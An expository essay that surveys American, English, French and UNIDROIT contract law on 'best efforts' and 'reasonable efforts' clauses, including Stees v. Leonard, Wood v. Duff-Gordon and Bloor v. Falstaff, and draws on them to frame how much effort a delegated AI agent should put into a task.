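# Contract-law effort standards as precedents for specifying how hard an AI should try

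## Promising a result and promising to try

When nobody can guarantee a result, many contracts oblige a party only to try for it. For example, a distributor may agree to use "best efforts" to sell a manufacturer's products, or a company buying a rival may agree to use "reasonable efforts" to get a competition regulator to approve the deal. Lawyers call such a term an efforts clause (in English usage, an "endeavours" clause). American judges have been deciding how much effort these clauses require for more than a century.

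These clauses address a common problem. A principal (anyone who delegates a task) usually names a goal without saying how much work to put into it. The agent (the person or AI system that carries out the task) can then pursue the goal with less or more effort than the principal wanted. For example, one agent asked to find a conference venue might book the first hotel on the list without checking that it has a large enough room. Another might call every hotel in the country, pay three deposits to keep options open, and still be negotiating a week later.

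In decision theory, a maximizer is an agent that picks the available action with the highest expected score on its goal. When choosing a venue, it has no reason to settle for a good one while more searching would raise the expected score, unless the score itself penalizes searching. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set threshold. It has no reason to look further once it has found such an action, but the definition also allows it to accept an extravagant one.

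The principal still has to decide how heavily to weigh a maximizer's time and side effects, or where to set a satisficer's threshold. Contract lawyers faced the same problem with human delegates and addressed it with words such as "reasonable" and "diligent", which require more than a token attempt and, on most readings, less than everything possible. Whether those words would work for an AI agent depends on what courts assume about people when they apply them.

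### When trying is no defence

In the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, effort is irrelevant by default. A promisor (the party who owes performance) who fails to perform is liable to the promisee (the party owed it), however hard the promisor tried. *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau, 2021) quotes the contracts scholar E. Allan Farnsworth as saying that "trying is not enough" in contract law.

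A standard example is *Stees v. Leonard*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1874. In August 1868 a firm of architects and builders contracted to put up a building for John and Washington Stees on their land in St. Paul. The firm had also drawn the plans, according to the case report in OpenJurist's *20 Minn*. The building collapsed during construction. In a separate lawsuit, *Bast v. Leonard* (Berry, 1870), a neighbour alleged that the three-storey brick and stone structure was nearly ready for its roof when it fell onto the premises next door. The builders started again, and the second building fell too. According to Casebriefs' *Stees v. Leonard*, they then refused to make a third attempt, pleading that the soil was quicksand, and the owners sued.

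The builders lost in *Stees v. Leonard*. Young held that a person who expressly promises to do something possible must do it unless an act of God, the law or the other party prevents it. "No hardship, no unforeseen hindrance, no difficulty short of absolute impossibility" would serve as an excuse. The builders had followed the specifications exactly, but they had promised a completed building, so they owed whatever completion required, including stronger foundations than the plans called for.

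According to Young's opinion, the builders themselves said the soil was "porous and spongy" and would not carry the building unless someone drained it. Building was therefore possible, and the duty to build included the duty to drain. Thau makes the decision look absurd by describing the lot as ground on which any structure was destined to collapse. The builders had a better grievance about evidence that Young excluded. They offered to prove that the owners had promised to keep the lot drained, had done so for a time and had then let it flood. Young excluded this evidence on technical grounds, because an oral promise made before the written contract could not vary it, and the builders had not properly pleaded a later promise and its part performance.

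Young relied on earlier cases in which builders had suffered similar misfortunes. One had lost a nearly finished house to an accidental fire, another a schoolhouse to lightning. In a New Jersey case, a gale blew down a school, and its replacement fell because the ground, which a pickaxe could hardly penetrate when the foundations were laid, had turned to mud. In each case the court left the loss with the builder, reasoning that one of two innocent parties had to bear it and the builder had agreed to. The rule also applied beyond buildings. *Anderson v. May* (Counsel Stack), an 1892 decision that followed *Stees*, held that losing the crop did not release a grower who had promised to raise and deliver a stated quantity of beans.

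Modern law is less strict than this. *Role of Effort in Contract Performance* (DiMatteo, Infantino and colleagues, 2025) describes the doctrines of force majeure, frustration and hardship, which can protect a party when the failure was not its fault. It also argues that common-law courts consider effort more often than the official rule suggests. Still, the rule remains the default, so contracting parties have to plan around it. Young explained how they could do so when he wrote that the builder's hardship came from carelessly assuming an "absolute" liability where he might have undertaken a "qualified" one.

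### What an efforts clause changes

An efforts clause is the usual way to qualify the liability. Without one, the Stees builders had an obligation of result, a duty that is broken if the promised outcome does not occur. Had they promised only to use reasonable efforts to complete the building, they would have had an obligation of effort, which is broken only if the promisor does not try as required. The fallen walls would then have been evidence, but they would not have decided the case. The court would have had to judge the builders' conduct by asking whether a competent builder would have tested the soil before digging, and whether one whose first structure had sunk into wet ground would have made sure of the drainage before putting up a second. The builders might well have lost on those questions too.

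A promisor who owes only effort meets the obligation by doing everything required, even if the result never comes. If the promisor does nothing and the result arrives by luck, the obligation is still broken, although the promisee may have no loss to sue for. The legal scholar Mark Gergen, whom Thau cites, compares best-efforts clauses to a negligence rule, the test that courts use for accidents. Under that test, the judge compares the defendant's conduct with a standard of care, and a bad outcome alone does not establish fault.

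Efforts clauses also clarify promises that would otherwise leave the required amount of work almost entirely open. Thau borrows an example from the drafting expert Kenneth Adams, in which a contract provides that "Jones shall promote the sale of Widgets". This could mean that Jones complies by spending a minute and a few dollars, or that Jones must keep promoting widgets into bankruptcy. As in the conference-venue problem, the promise sets no minimum or maximum amount of work. Writing "shall use reasonable efforts to promote" rules out both extremes, though Thau concedes that the parties may then dispute what "reasonable" means.

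Parties tend to use such a clause when success depends partly on things the promisor can't control. In *Akorn v. Fresenius*, a 2018 dispute over a pharmaceutical merger that Thau quotes, a Delaware court described the usual practice in company acquisitions. Each side promises definite results for matters within its control and keeps the efforts standard for matters that depend on third parties or outside events. For example, a buyer can promise to file its merger papers by Friday, but not that the regulator will approve them. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of transnational commercial law, gives antitrust clearance as a typical use of best-efforts clauses in international contracts. It adds that parties sometimes also apply one to the promisor's main obligation, when nobody can know at signing whether the project will succeed.

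Such a division makes sense for both parties. A promisor who had to guarantee a regulator's decision would charge for the risk or refuse the deal, and the guarantee would not make approval any more likely once the promisor had done all it could. The promisee can usefully buy only the part of the outcome that the promisor's conduct affects. Thau gives the example of a mother who offers her teenage son a puppy if he makes the effort required to earn straight As. She ties the reward to his effort because a teacher may grade arbitrarily and the boy may fall ill. But she then has to judge how much he worked, which is harder than reading a report card.

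French law builds the same division into its general theory of contract, distinguishing obligations of result (*obligations de résultat*) from obligations of means (*obligations de moyens*), in other words, obligations of effort. According to DiMatteo and colleagues, liability is strict for an obligation of result, whereas breach of an obligation of means depends on fault. They also find both categories in Chile, Peru and Argentina, whose legal systems drew on French and Italian models. The practical difference from the common law is where the analysis starts. An American lawyer starts with strict liability and looks for words that soften it, while a French lawyer first asks which kind of obligation the promisor undertook.

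### Deciding which promise someone made

People often don't make clear which kind of promise they mean, so courts need a way to tell. The most explicit test is in the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, a set of model rules from the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT). The Principles restate common ground between legal systems. They are not a statute, but parties can adopt them and arbitrators can apply them.

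Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts (2016) sets out both duties. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it. A party with a "duty of best efforts" must make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make. The official comments give the example of two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 units in a year and sells 13,000, so it has failed to perform its duty. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, with no minimum, and must take the steps a reasonable distributor would take in that market, such as advertising, visiting customers and providing proper service. Because the comparison is with a person "of the same kind", a specialist firm chosen for its expertise owes more than a less sophisticated one.

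Article 5.1.5 then lists four factors for deciding which duty a party undertook. Other factors can also count, and the comments treat the decision largely as a matter of interpretation.

The first factor on the list is the contract's wording. A contractor who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" has promised a result, while one who undertakes "to try to complete" it by then has promised effort. The price and other terms can also affect how the promise is interpreted. An unusually high price suggests that the promisee was paying for a guarantee, and a penalty for failure or a fee that depends on success may also help show what the parties meant.

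Another factor is the normal risk of failure. In the comments, an undertaking to deliver 20 tons of steel is a promise of a result because such deliveries rarely go wrong. The comments contrast this with a space agency's undertaking to put a satellite into orbit when 22 per cent of past launches have failed. No sensible customer would take the agency to be guaranteeing the orbit. (The figure is illustrative and appeared in Fontaine's 1993 draft commentary, *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*.) The last factor is the promisee's influence over the outcome. A company that trains a customer's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, since the customer chooses whom to send and the engineers may not pay attention.

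A surgeon and a courier illustrate the factors well. The Principles cover international commercial contracts, so they don't govern a patient's agreement with a surgeon, but the four factors are still easy to apply to it.

| Factor | Surgeon removing a tumour | Courier taking a parcel across town |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Agrees to operate; makes no promise of a cure | "Delivered by noon" |
| Price and other terms | Fee due whether or not the patient recovers | Extra charge for the timed slot, refund if late |
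| Normal risk | Considerable, even with excellent care | Low |
| Promisee's influence | Patient's general health and conduct after surgery | Little beyond giving the right address |
| Likely duty | Effort | Result |

The two cases feel obvious because all four factors agree in each column. On other facts, the factors can conflict. If the courier's customer wants a parcel taken into a flooded district where half the roads are closed, the risk factor favours a duty of effort, while "by noon" still reads like a guarantee. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give the wording, and article 5.1.5 gives no formula for that.

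One job can also contain both duties. In an example from the UNIDROIT comments, a firm repairing a defective machine may owe only best efforts on the general quality of the repair but a definite result on replacing certain spare parts. Similarly, a surgeon who cannot promise a cure can reasonably promise to operate on the correct knee. Much delegated work combines an uncertain overall aim with simple steps that the agent fully controls. Treating the whole job as an obligation of effort would wrongly excuse failures in those steps.

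### Effort duties that nobody wrote down

Courts sometimes read a duty of effort into a contract that doesn't state one. The leading American case is *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, decided by New York's highest court in 1917.

Lady Duff-Gordon was a fashion designer whose endorsement helped to sell dresses, hats and parasols. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right, for at least a year from April 1915, to place her endorsement on other people's designs and to sell or license her own. In return she would receive half of all profits and revenues from the contracts he made. She then endorsed products without his knowledge and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that no contract existed because he had never promised to do anything. The written terms supported her, since they obliged Wood to share whatever he earned but contained no express duty to earn it.

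Cardozo (1917), in *Wood v. Duff-Gordon*, inferred that Wood had promised to make an effort, because the arrangement would have made little sense otherwise. Lady Duff-Gordon had given up the right to market her own name except through Wood, and her only payment was a share of what his work brought in, so "unless he gave his efforts, she could never get anything." Cardozo would not suppose that she had meant to put herself at Wood's mercy. He also relied on a recital that Wood had a business organisation suited to the work, which implied that Wood would use it, and on Wood's promises to account for the money monthly and to take out whatever patents and copyrights he judged necessary.

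The lower court had thought those last promises worthless because a duty to account for profits means nothing without a duty to seek them. Cardozo agreed that the promises would be pointless without a duty to try, but he took their presence as evidence that both parties had assumed one. He therefore held that Wood had promised "reasonable efforts to bring profits and revenues into existence", and that Lady Duff-Gordon was bound as well. The vote was four to three, so the judges did not all accept this inference.

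In *Wood*, Cardozo established that a duty of effort existed but left open how much effort it required. The case reached the court on a demurrer, an argument that a claim fails even if all its factual allegations are true, so the court did not have to decide whether Wood had tried hard enough. Cardozo's reasons also depend on the exclusive grant. DiMatteo and colleagues treat exclusive agency as the main example of an implied effort duty. They write that when an agent fails to win the contracts the principal hoped for, breach depends on whether the agent made a reasonable and concerted effort and on whether the agency was exclusive. Without exclusivity, the principal can respond to a lazy agent by hiring someone else.

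American legislatures later wrote a similar duty into statute for the sale of goods. Section 2-306(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact individually, covers exclusive dealing, such as a manufacturer's agreement to supply only one dealer in a territory. The version in the State of Minnesota's *Output, Requirements and Exclusive Dealings* (2025) requires the seller to use best efforts to supply the goods and the buyer to use best efforts to promote their sale. This duty is a default that applies "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties can specify a different level of effort, or none, in their contract.

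The vocabulary is looser than one might expect from a statute. Cardozo wrote of "reasonable efforts", the code uses "best efforts", and the official comment, as published by the D.C. Council (1963), explains the rule as one of "reasonable diligence as well as good faith". The Hawaii State Legislature prints the same comment, which also applies this duty to an exclusive agent who made no express commitment. If the drafters saw a difference between best efforts and reasonable diligence, they did not state it here.

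The first subsection of 2-306 deals with the opposite danger, that one party will stretch an open term too far. A buyer may contract for all the goods it requires without naming a quantity. But its requirements must be genuine and arise in good faith, and it may not demand a quantity unreasonably disproportionate to any stated estimate or, if there is none, to normal or comparable past requirements. Even though the contract sets no maximum, a bakery that has always needed ten tons of flour a month cannot demand a thousand just because the market price has doubled and it wants to resell the surplus.

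### The parts of an efforts clause

Suppose a court has to apply a distributor's promise "to use commercially reasonable efforts, comparable to those it devotes to its own products of similar potential, to sell the product in Spain, without any duty to sell at a loss".

The goal is to sell the product in Spain. This is vague, because the distributor could pursue the most units, the most revenue or a lasting place in the market, and those aims call for different campaigns. The level of effort is "commercially reasonable". Lawyers negotiate hard over whether to use that phrase, "reasonable" or "best", although Thau finds that most American courts see no difference between best and reasonable efforts.

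An adjective alone gives a judge little to measure against, and Thau notes that some courts refuse to enforce an efforts clause that lacks objective criteria. The yardstick is the comparison that supplies those criteria. In the sample clause, it is how the distributor treats its own similar products, while in Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles, it is the conduct of a reasonable person of the same kind. The choice of yardstick can decide a case, because a distributor that neglects all its products equally may satisfy the sample clause but fail the UNIDROIT test.

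The limits set the point where the duty stops, even if more effort would bring more sales. In the sample, the distributor need not sell at a loss. Adams's widget contract had no such limit, so it could be read as requiring effort to the point of bankruptcy. Limits can also cover harm to third parties or breaches of the law, but the sample includes neither.

It also does not mention proof. In *Stees* the owners could show that the building did not exist. Poor sales in Spain could be due to a bad market or an idle distributor, so the manufacturer has to find out how many customers the distributor visited, what it spent on advertising and what it did for its own products in the same months. The distributor holds most of those records.

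## Does "best efforts" mean doing everything possible?

American judges generally hold that "best efforts" doesn't mean doing everything possible, but they agree much less on what it does mean. Because "best" is a superlative, the phrase can look like a promise to make the greatest possible effort. On that reading, the promisor has to act as a maximizer of the promisee's goal. A distributor that owed best efforts to sell a product in Spain would have to run whichever campaign sold the most, whatever it cost. Many practising lawyers believe the phrase means roughly this.

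### The literal reading

*Black's Law Dictionary*, the standard American legal dictionary, supports the literal reading. The eleventh edition, which Thau quotes, defines best efforts as all actions rationally calculated to achieve the objective, "to the point of leaving no possible route to success untried". The entry for reasonable efforts doesn't require exhausting every possibility, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that this requirement is what distinguishes "best" from "reasonable".

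Some practitioners go further. One drafting handbook that Thau quotes says best efforts includes using "all possible financial resources". Thau also quotes Kenneth Adams on the conventional wisdom among corporate lawyers, which is that the promisor must do everything in its power, even if it bankrupts itself. A law firm's newsletter that Adams criticizes on his blog, Adams Drafting, says best efforts requires "every action, short of bankruptcy".

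There is a decent argument for taking "best" at face value. Lawyers spend billable hours trying to get the word out of their clients' contracts, so they presumably think it makes the obligation more demanding. A judge who gives it no effect then gives the promisee less than both sides thought it had been promised. Some promisees also have good reason to want an extreme promise. For example, someone who has sold a business for a share of its future sales can no longer run it and depends entirely on the buyer's work.

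In Adams Drafting's *What the Heck Does "Best Efforts" Mean*, Adams treats the phrase as an idiom, the contract equivalent of "I'll do my best", which in ordinary speech commits the speaker to whatever makes sense in the circumstances. For example, a guest who promises to do her best to arrive by eight has not promised to charter a helicopter. On his account, the literal meaning came from litigants, who used the dictionary sense of "best" ("surpassing all others") to argue that the other side owed extraordinary measures.

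The most famous phrase supporting the literal reading comes from an English case, *Sheffield District Railway v. Great Central Railway* (1911). The Great Central had agreed to use its best endeavours to develop traffic on the Sheffield company's line. The court held that the words did not mean second-best endeavours and that the Great Central must, broadly speaking, "leave no stone unturned". But in the same passage, the court also said that the company need not spend beyond the limits of reason on the service, a qualification lawyers tend to forget.

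The Court of Appeal built the qualification into its test in *IBM v. Rockware Glass* (1980). IBM had agreed to buy land subject to planning permission, and to use its best endeavours to obtain that permission. The parties disputed whether IBM only had to apply to the local authority or also had to appeal to the government minister. The court held that IBM had to appeal. It was required to take every step in its power that could produce the permission, provided that a "prudent, determined and reasonable owner" who wanted the permission for himself would take that step.

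Under this test, the promisor must take every step on a limited list. A determined owner would appeal against a refusal if the appeal had a fair chance and cost little compared with the land, but would not spend more on lawyers than the site is worth. Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, a guide to both countries' law, calls the belief that spending must be unlimited "overly burdensome". How much loss an English promisor must accept is a separate question.

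### The brewer that stopped trying

The American case that lawyers cite most often on "best efforts" is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, which is about a declining brand of beer. Friendly (1979) wrote the opinion for a federal appeals court in New York.

P. Ballantine & Sons of Newark brewed cheap beers for the north-eastern states. Its sales began to fall in 1961, and it lost money from 1965. A property conglomerate with no brewing experience bought it in 1969 and raised its advertising to $1 million a year. Sales grew, but the brewery never had a profitable month and lost $15.5 million in 33 months.

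In March 1972, Falstaff, a larger brewer, bought the Ballantine brands and distribution network for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over the next six years. To protect the royalty, the contract required Falstaff to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales" and to pay $1.1 million for each remaining year if it substantially stopped distributing Ballantine beer. James Bloor, the trustee in charge of reorganizing the seller, later sued under both clauses.

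For three years Falstaff kept the old methods, spending the same $1 million on advertising and delivering to small accounts from its own warehouses, but sales fell. By its own reckoning, Falstaff had lost $22 million on Ballantine by June 1975, and that spring it could not meet its payroll. Paul Kalmanovitz, who had spent 40 years in the industry, put in $13 million and took control.

Kalmanovitz cut Ballantine's advertising budget to $115,000. He closed four of the six retail distribution centres, including a depot in North Bergen, New Jersey, that supplied small shops and bars around New York. The two distributors that replaced it served far fewer customers. Ballantine's sales were 30 per cent below their 1974 level in 1975 and 46 per cent below it in 1976. Sales by brewers outside the largest 15 were 2 per cent above their 1974 level in 1975 and 13 per cent below it in 1976. Falstaff itself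 recovered well and earned $8.7 million in 1976.

The trial judge, Brieant, found that Falstaff had broken the best-efforts clause, and Friendly agreed. Falstaff's lawyers had relied on *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons*, a 1975 decision by New York's highest court about a bakery that stopped making breadcrumbs for a buyer entitled to its whole output. The court said that the bakery could stop before the contract's notice period ended only if its losses would be "more than trivial". Falstaff argued that it likewise did not have to do anything for Ballantine that would cause it more than trivial losses.

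Friendly did not think the case depended on that. Kalmanovitz had summed up his policy as selling beer at the brewery to anyone who came and got it. Friendly held that once the danger of insolvency had passed, the collapse in sales obliged Falstaff "at least to explore" whether it could slow the decline without substantial losses. Falstaff had not done so, and several of its failures had little to do with saving money. It chose a distributor in New York that owned a competing brand, did not take up Guinness-Harp's offer to distribute Ballantine in the city, and stopped setting sales goals for its salesmen. It also had a motive to neglect Ballantine, since Falstaff beer contained the same ingredients, sold at a higher price and carried no royalty.

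Falstaff replied that it had treated the two brands alike. Friendly thought Brieant had gone too far in faulting Falstaff for advertising its own beer heavily in Texas and Ballantine not at all, since Texas was Falstaff's home market. But equal treatment was only part of Falstaff's duty. Management could sacrifice as much of its own brands' volume as it liked for profit, but it had bought Ballantine partly with a royalty on volume and had promised to keep that volume high. It therefore could not put profit first with Ballantine "without fair consideration of the effect on Ballantine volume".

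Friendly also held that the clause "did not require Falstaff to spend itself into bankruptcy" and that the company could give reasonable consideration to its own interests. Brieant had written in a footnote that financial hardship, even to the point of insolvency, excuses nobody from a contract, but Friendly concluded that Brieant had not applied so harsh a rule.

The limit on required effort is unclear because Friendly described it in two ways. When explaining the breach, he asked about steps "not involving substantial losses". When allocating the burden of proof, he held that Bloor could meet his burden by showing that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about Ballantine's volume, without identifying what Falstaff should have done. Falstaff then had to prove that any significant step it could have taken would have been "financially disastrous". A company with $12 million in cash, as Falstaff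 had by the end of 1976, can take a substantial loss without financial disaster. Friendly didn't have to choose between the two tests, because Falstaff had neglected steps that would have cost almost nothing. He admitted that New York law on the subject was "far from clear".

### What the case settled

Farnsworth thought the decision added little precision, since Falstaff "fell so far short of the mark". *Best Efforts?* (Miller 2006) quotes this complaint but defends the decision because it at least shows judges which facts to examine. It also quotes *In Search of Best Efforts* (Goldberg 2000), which notes that some commentators found the breach too egregious to test the boundaries of the duty.

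Goldberg objects that the usual reading of *Bloor* leaves courts with an incoherent standard. *Desperately Seeking Consideration* (Goldberg, 2007) says New York judges require a promisor to do things that lose money, "just not too much money". His example is *Feld*, in which a bakery asked the buyer of its breadcrumbs to pay seven cents a pound instead of six, and dismantled its toasting oven when the buyer refused. Goldberg infers that six cents did not cover the running costs and that seven would have. Yet the court wanted more evidence about the bakery's costs and motives, and it never explained why shutting a loss-making operation would show bad faith. The buyer had other suppliers and very little at stake, and Goldberg thinks the judges gave it protection it had not paid for.

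He raises the same problem about Otis Wood, Lady Duff-Gordon's agent. An agent usually represents many clients, and most of them will earn little. If each client can demand work that loses the agent money, the agent owes far more than it would have agreed to. Wood also knew how to promise best efforts when he meant to, because he had done so expressly in an earlier contract with Rose O'Neill, who created the Kewpie doll. She accused him in court of breaking that promise. Geis (2008), in *Economics as Context for Contract Law*, finds the history persuasive but points out that a vague duty may also save a genuine deal that was carelessly drafted. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

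Goldberg would have courts rely on the protections that commercial parties write for themselves, such as minimum quantities and fixed payments. The Ballantine contract had one, a payment of $1.1 million a year if Falstaff abandoned the brand, but it wasn't enough. Ballantine sold 518,899 barrels in 1977, so the royalty, at 50 cents a barrel, was about $260,000. Abandoning the brand would have cost Falstaff more than four times as much, so its cheapest course was to keep selling a little beer and make no effort to sell more. Bloor argued that a 63 per cent fall in sales since 1974 amounted to abandonment, but Friendly disagreed, partly because small brewers were losing ground everywhere. Only the best-efforts clause covered the case in which Falstaff kept the brand but didn't try to sell it. A minimum royalty would have covered that case more precisely, but the parties hadn't written one.

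### Less than everything under the sun

The federal appeals court for New England has also rejected the literal reading, in plainer terms. In *Triple-A Baseball Club Associates v. Northeastern Baseball* (1987), it said it had found no case "holding that 'best efforts' means every conceivable effort", and that neither side had cited one. In *Coady Corp. v. Toyota Motor Distributors, Inc*, a Massachusetts Toyota dealer sued the carmaker's regional distributor. Boudin (2004) wrote for the court that a reasonableness test implicitly qualifies best efforts, which "cannot mean everything possible under the sun".

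Miller describes a case that shows the difference this makes. NCNB, a North Carolina bank, had promised its best efforts to arrange financing for a wood-fired power station in New Hampshire. The owner refused to pay the bank's fees, complaining among other things that the bank had not approached every investor who might have been interested and had not marketed the project as aggressively as it could. Under the definition in *Black's*, each investor the bank had missed would be an untried route to success. The court nevertheless ruled for the bank. The bank had repeatedly delayed the search because it expected to raise money more easily once the owner had settled a zoning dispute and a quarrel between its partners, and the judge found those decisions "rational and plausible".

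Judges who agree that best efforts is less than everything have defined it in three main ways, according to Thau.

A minority treat best efforts as good faith. In *Western Geophysical v. Bolt* (1978), the court that would decide *Bloor* a year later upheld a ruling that best efforts required only "active exploitation in good faith". But American law already implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so, as Miller argues, the parties might as well have left the clause out. The court in *Triple-A* defended treating the two as equivalent by saying it knew of no case where a party had acted in good faith and still fallen short of best efforts. Thau offers *Van Valkenburgh v. Hayden*, a 1972 New York decision against a publisher that commissioned a rival to its own author's book, as a case where a party broke its best-efforts promise without breaching good faith. The example is weaker than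 Thau suggests, because Friendly wrote in *Bloor* that the same publisher had acted "in clear bad faith".

Farnsworth argued for diligence instead. He wrote that good faith has "honesty and fairness at its core", whereas best efforts "has diligence as its essence". A promisor can be honest without being diligent. Suppose a distributor tells a manufacturer in January that its sales staff will be too busy to visit any customers this year. The distributor has been honest, but it has not tried to sell the product. Under Farnsworth's definition, which several courts have adopted, a best-efforts clause adds a duty beyond good faith. In 2012, for example, a federal court in Maryland held that a promise of best efforts contains separate requirements of good faith and reasonable diligence.

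Thau objects that the line between the two is hard to find. *Black's* defines diligence as the attention and care required from a person in a given situation, so a judge must still decide what the situation required. One Pennsylvania judge dismissed the distinction as a "semantic quibble". That seems too harsh, since idleness and dishonesty call for different evidence. But "diligence" identifies only the kind of failure to look for, so a distributor can't work out from it whether ten customer visits a month are enough.

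The third definition is "all reasonable efforts", which Thau considers the most demanding of the three. A federal court in Washington applied it to a government agency that had promised its best efforts to comply with a settlement. A New York court similarly required the parties to a land purchase to "pursue all reasonable methods" of meeting the contract's conditions. Like the test in *Rockware*, this definition narrows the list of steps but requires every one that remains. Read strictly, it would put a promisor in breach for skipping one of five reasonable steps, even if the other four made a respectable attempt. Whether "best efforts" therefore demands more than "reasonable efforts" is disputed. Courts often mix the definitions. The New England court equated best efforts with good faith in *Triple-A* and with reasonableness in *Coady*.

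### The effort that maximizes joint surplus

None of these definitions gives a way to weigh more sales for one party against more cost for the other. Farnsworth, as Miller quotes him, thought the sharpest conflict arose when the promisor wanted to maximize net profit and the promisee wanted to maximize gross receipts. Ballantine's royalty created that conflict because Falstaff paid for the advertising, while Bloor's side collected 50 cents a barrel whether or not the beer made money.

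In a 1981 article, *Principles of Relational Contracts*, Charles Goetz and Robert Scott proposed a way to resolve it, starting from what the parties would have wanted when they signed. According to Krishnan and Santhanam (2007), in *Defining "Best Efforts" In Licensing*, Goetz and Scott recommended that courts require the effort that maximizes the parties' joint profit, unless the contract provides otherwise. Joint profit, which economists also call joint surplus, is the combined gain to both parties after all costs, including the cost of effort.

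An example shows how this differs from what either party would choose alone. Suppose a distributor's effort, *e*, brings in revenue of 40*e* − *e*². The squared term means each extra unit brings in less than the last, as the distributor runs out of easy customers. Effort costs the distributor 12 per unit, and the two parties split the revenue equally.

The distributor keeps half the revenue and pays the whole cost, so its profit is 20*e* − *e*²/2 − 12*e*, or 8*e* − *e*²/2. This is highest at *e* = 8. Beyond that, the distributor's half of the extra revenue no longer covers the 12 that another unit of effort costs. The manufacturer receives 20*e* − *e*²/2 and pays nothing for effort, so it would like the distributor to continue until revenue stops growing, at *e* = 20. Joint surplus is all the revenue minus all the cost, or 28*e* − *e*², which peaks at *e* = 14. The table also includes *e*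 = 16, where the distributor breaks even.

| Effort | Revenue | Cost of effort | Distributor's profit | Manufacturer's share | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 96 | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| 14 | 364 | 168 | 14 | 182 | 196 |
| 16 | 384 | 192 | 0 | 192 | 192 |
| 20 | 400 | 240 | −40 | 200 | 160 |

Taken literally, "best efforts" means an effort level of 20, because any further effort would reduce revenue. At that level the distributor loses 40, and the joint surplus is no higher than at 8, the level the distributor would choose in its own interest.

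Two businesses negotiating in advance would have little reason to agree on either extreme. Moving from 8 to 14 gains the manufacturer 54 and costs the distributor 18, so the manufacturer could pay an extra 30 at signing and both would come out ahead. Moving from 14 to 20 gains the manufacturer only 18 and costs the distributor 54, so no payment could leave both better off. This is the best argument for Goetz and Scott's reading, because it explains why someone would sign a best-efforts clause and why neither side would normally mean it literally.

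*Bloor* rules out 8, at least for a distributor that chooses it by considering only its own profit. *Coady* and *Triple-A* rule out 20 as a general requirement. Friendly's test of "substantial losses" probably does too, since the distributor would lose a sixth of what it spent. But Friendly's other test would still allow a court to require 20 of a rich promisor, because a distributor with 1,000 in the bank can lose 40 without disaster.

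None of these cases sets the required effort at 14 units. A manufacturer could even use *Bloor* to demand 16, because the distributor would still lose nothing. Goetz and Scott would call those last two units wasteful, because they cost 24 and bring in only 20. It is also unclear from the cases whether a distributor that stopped at 11 or 12, after honestly considering what more it could do, would be in breach.

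The joint-surplus test can also be applied to *Bloor*. Falstaff kept everything a barrel earned except the 50-cent royalty. If a barrel made 30 cents before the royalty, selling it would add to the joint surplus, even though Falstaff would end up 20 cents worse off. Selling a barrel that lost a dollar before the royalty would reduce the joint surplus. Falstaff put its Ballantine losses at nearly $7 million a year under the old methods, while the royalty on its 1974 sales was worth about $700,000. The comparison is rough, because some of those losses would have continued however much beer Falstaff sold, but it suggests that Falstaff was right to abandon the expensive programme but should not have ignored the cheap alternatives. Friendly's emphasis on steps Falstaff could have taken without substantial losses supports much the same conclusion.

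But Goetz and Scott's rule applies only where the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and Falstaff had promised a *high* volume of sales (the italics are Friendly's). A seller may bargain for more volume than the joint surplus would justify, and a court that overrode that bargain to make it more efficient would be rewriting the contract.

Krishnan and Santhanam make a more practical objection. They think the maximum joint return is almost impossible to calculate, because nobody has the necessary figures and the market keeps changing. In the example, if a new competitor reduced revenue to 36*e* − *e*², the best joint effort would fall from 14 to 12, and a judge working from old invoices could easily miss the change. They also argue that judging a licensee only by the final outcome misses the chance to correct its course along the way. Kornhauser and Macleod (2005) go further and treat best-efforts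 clauses as "perhaps poorly drafted" control terms, similar to the provision in a building contract that governs changes after work has begun. On that view, the parties never fixed a level of effort for a court to discover.

### One optimum or an acceptable range

The way the courts handled damages suggests that they were not looking for the optimal level of effort. To calculate Bloor's damages, Brieant assumed that Ballantine's sales would have declined only as fast as those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers sold mainly in the north-east. Friendly accepted the estimate. He conceded that it might overcompensate Bloor, since Falstaff was "not necessarily required to do whatever Rheingold and Schaefer did", but he made Falstaff bear the uncertainty because it had broken its promise. Neither judge decided how much advertising or how many depots Falstaff had owed.

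A Maryland appeals court was just as reluctant in *First Union v. Steele Software* (2003), which Miller also discusses. First Union, a bank, had promised its best efforts to direct title searches and appraisals for its home loans to Steele. A year before the contract ended, it announced that it had met its minimum volume and would send no more. Steele argued that best efforts entitled it to between 75 and 85 per cent of the bank's work, and the trial judge had read the clause as requiring more than half. The appeals court refused to set any percentage, noting that a bank has good reason to use several suppliers. It still upheld the jury's finding of breach and an award of more than $37 million, based on the work Steele would have received if First Union had made reasonably diligent efforts.

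A federal court in Illinois held in *Autotech v. Automationdirect.com* (2008), which Thau quotes, that a promisor can satisfy a best-efforts clause by "any of a wide range of possible levels and types of performance" consistent with good faith. The court used the weakest of the three definitions, so its range probably includes levels of effort that most judges would reject. But a range fits *Bloor*, *NCNB* and *First Union* better than any single optimum does.

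Accepting a range of effort levels near the best one also costs the parties little. In the distributor example, efforts of 12 and 16 both produce a joint surplus of 192, only 2 per cent below the maximum. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, as smooth curves generally are. To find the exact peak, the parties would have to pay for expert evidence, and they would gain only 4. Losses grow quickly further from the peak, and judges do intervene in those cases, as they did in Falstaff's.

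The courts' approach is closer to satisficing, except that the promisor may not stop at the first acceptable option. Friendly expected Falstaff to look for inexpensive ways to sell more Ballantine before settling for less. Courts applying "all reasonable efforts" clauses similarly require every reasonable step. They do not maximize the promisee's goal or calculate the joint surplus, although their results are often compatible with maximizing that surplus.

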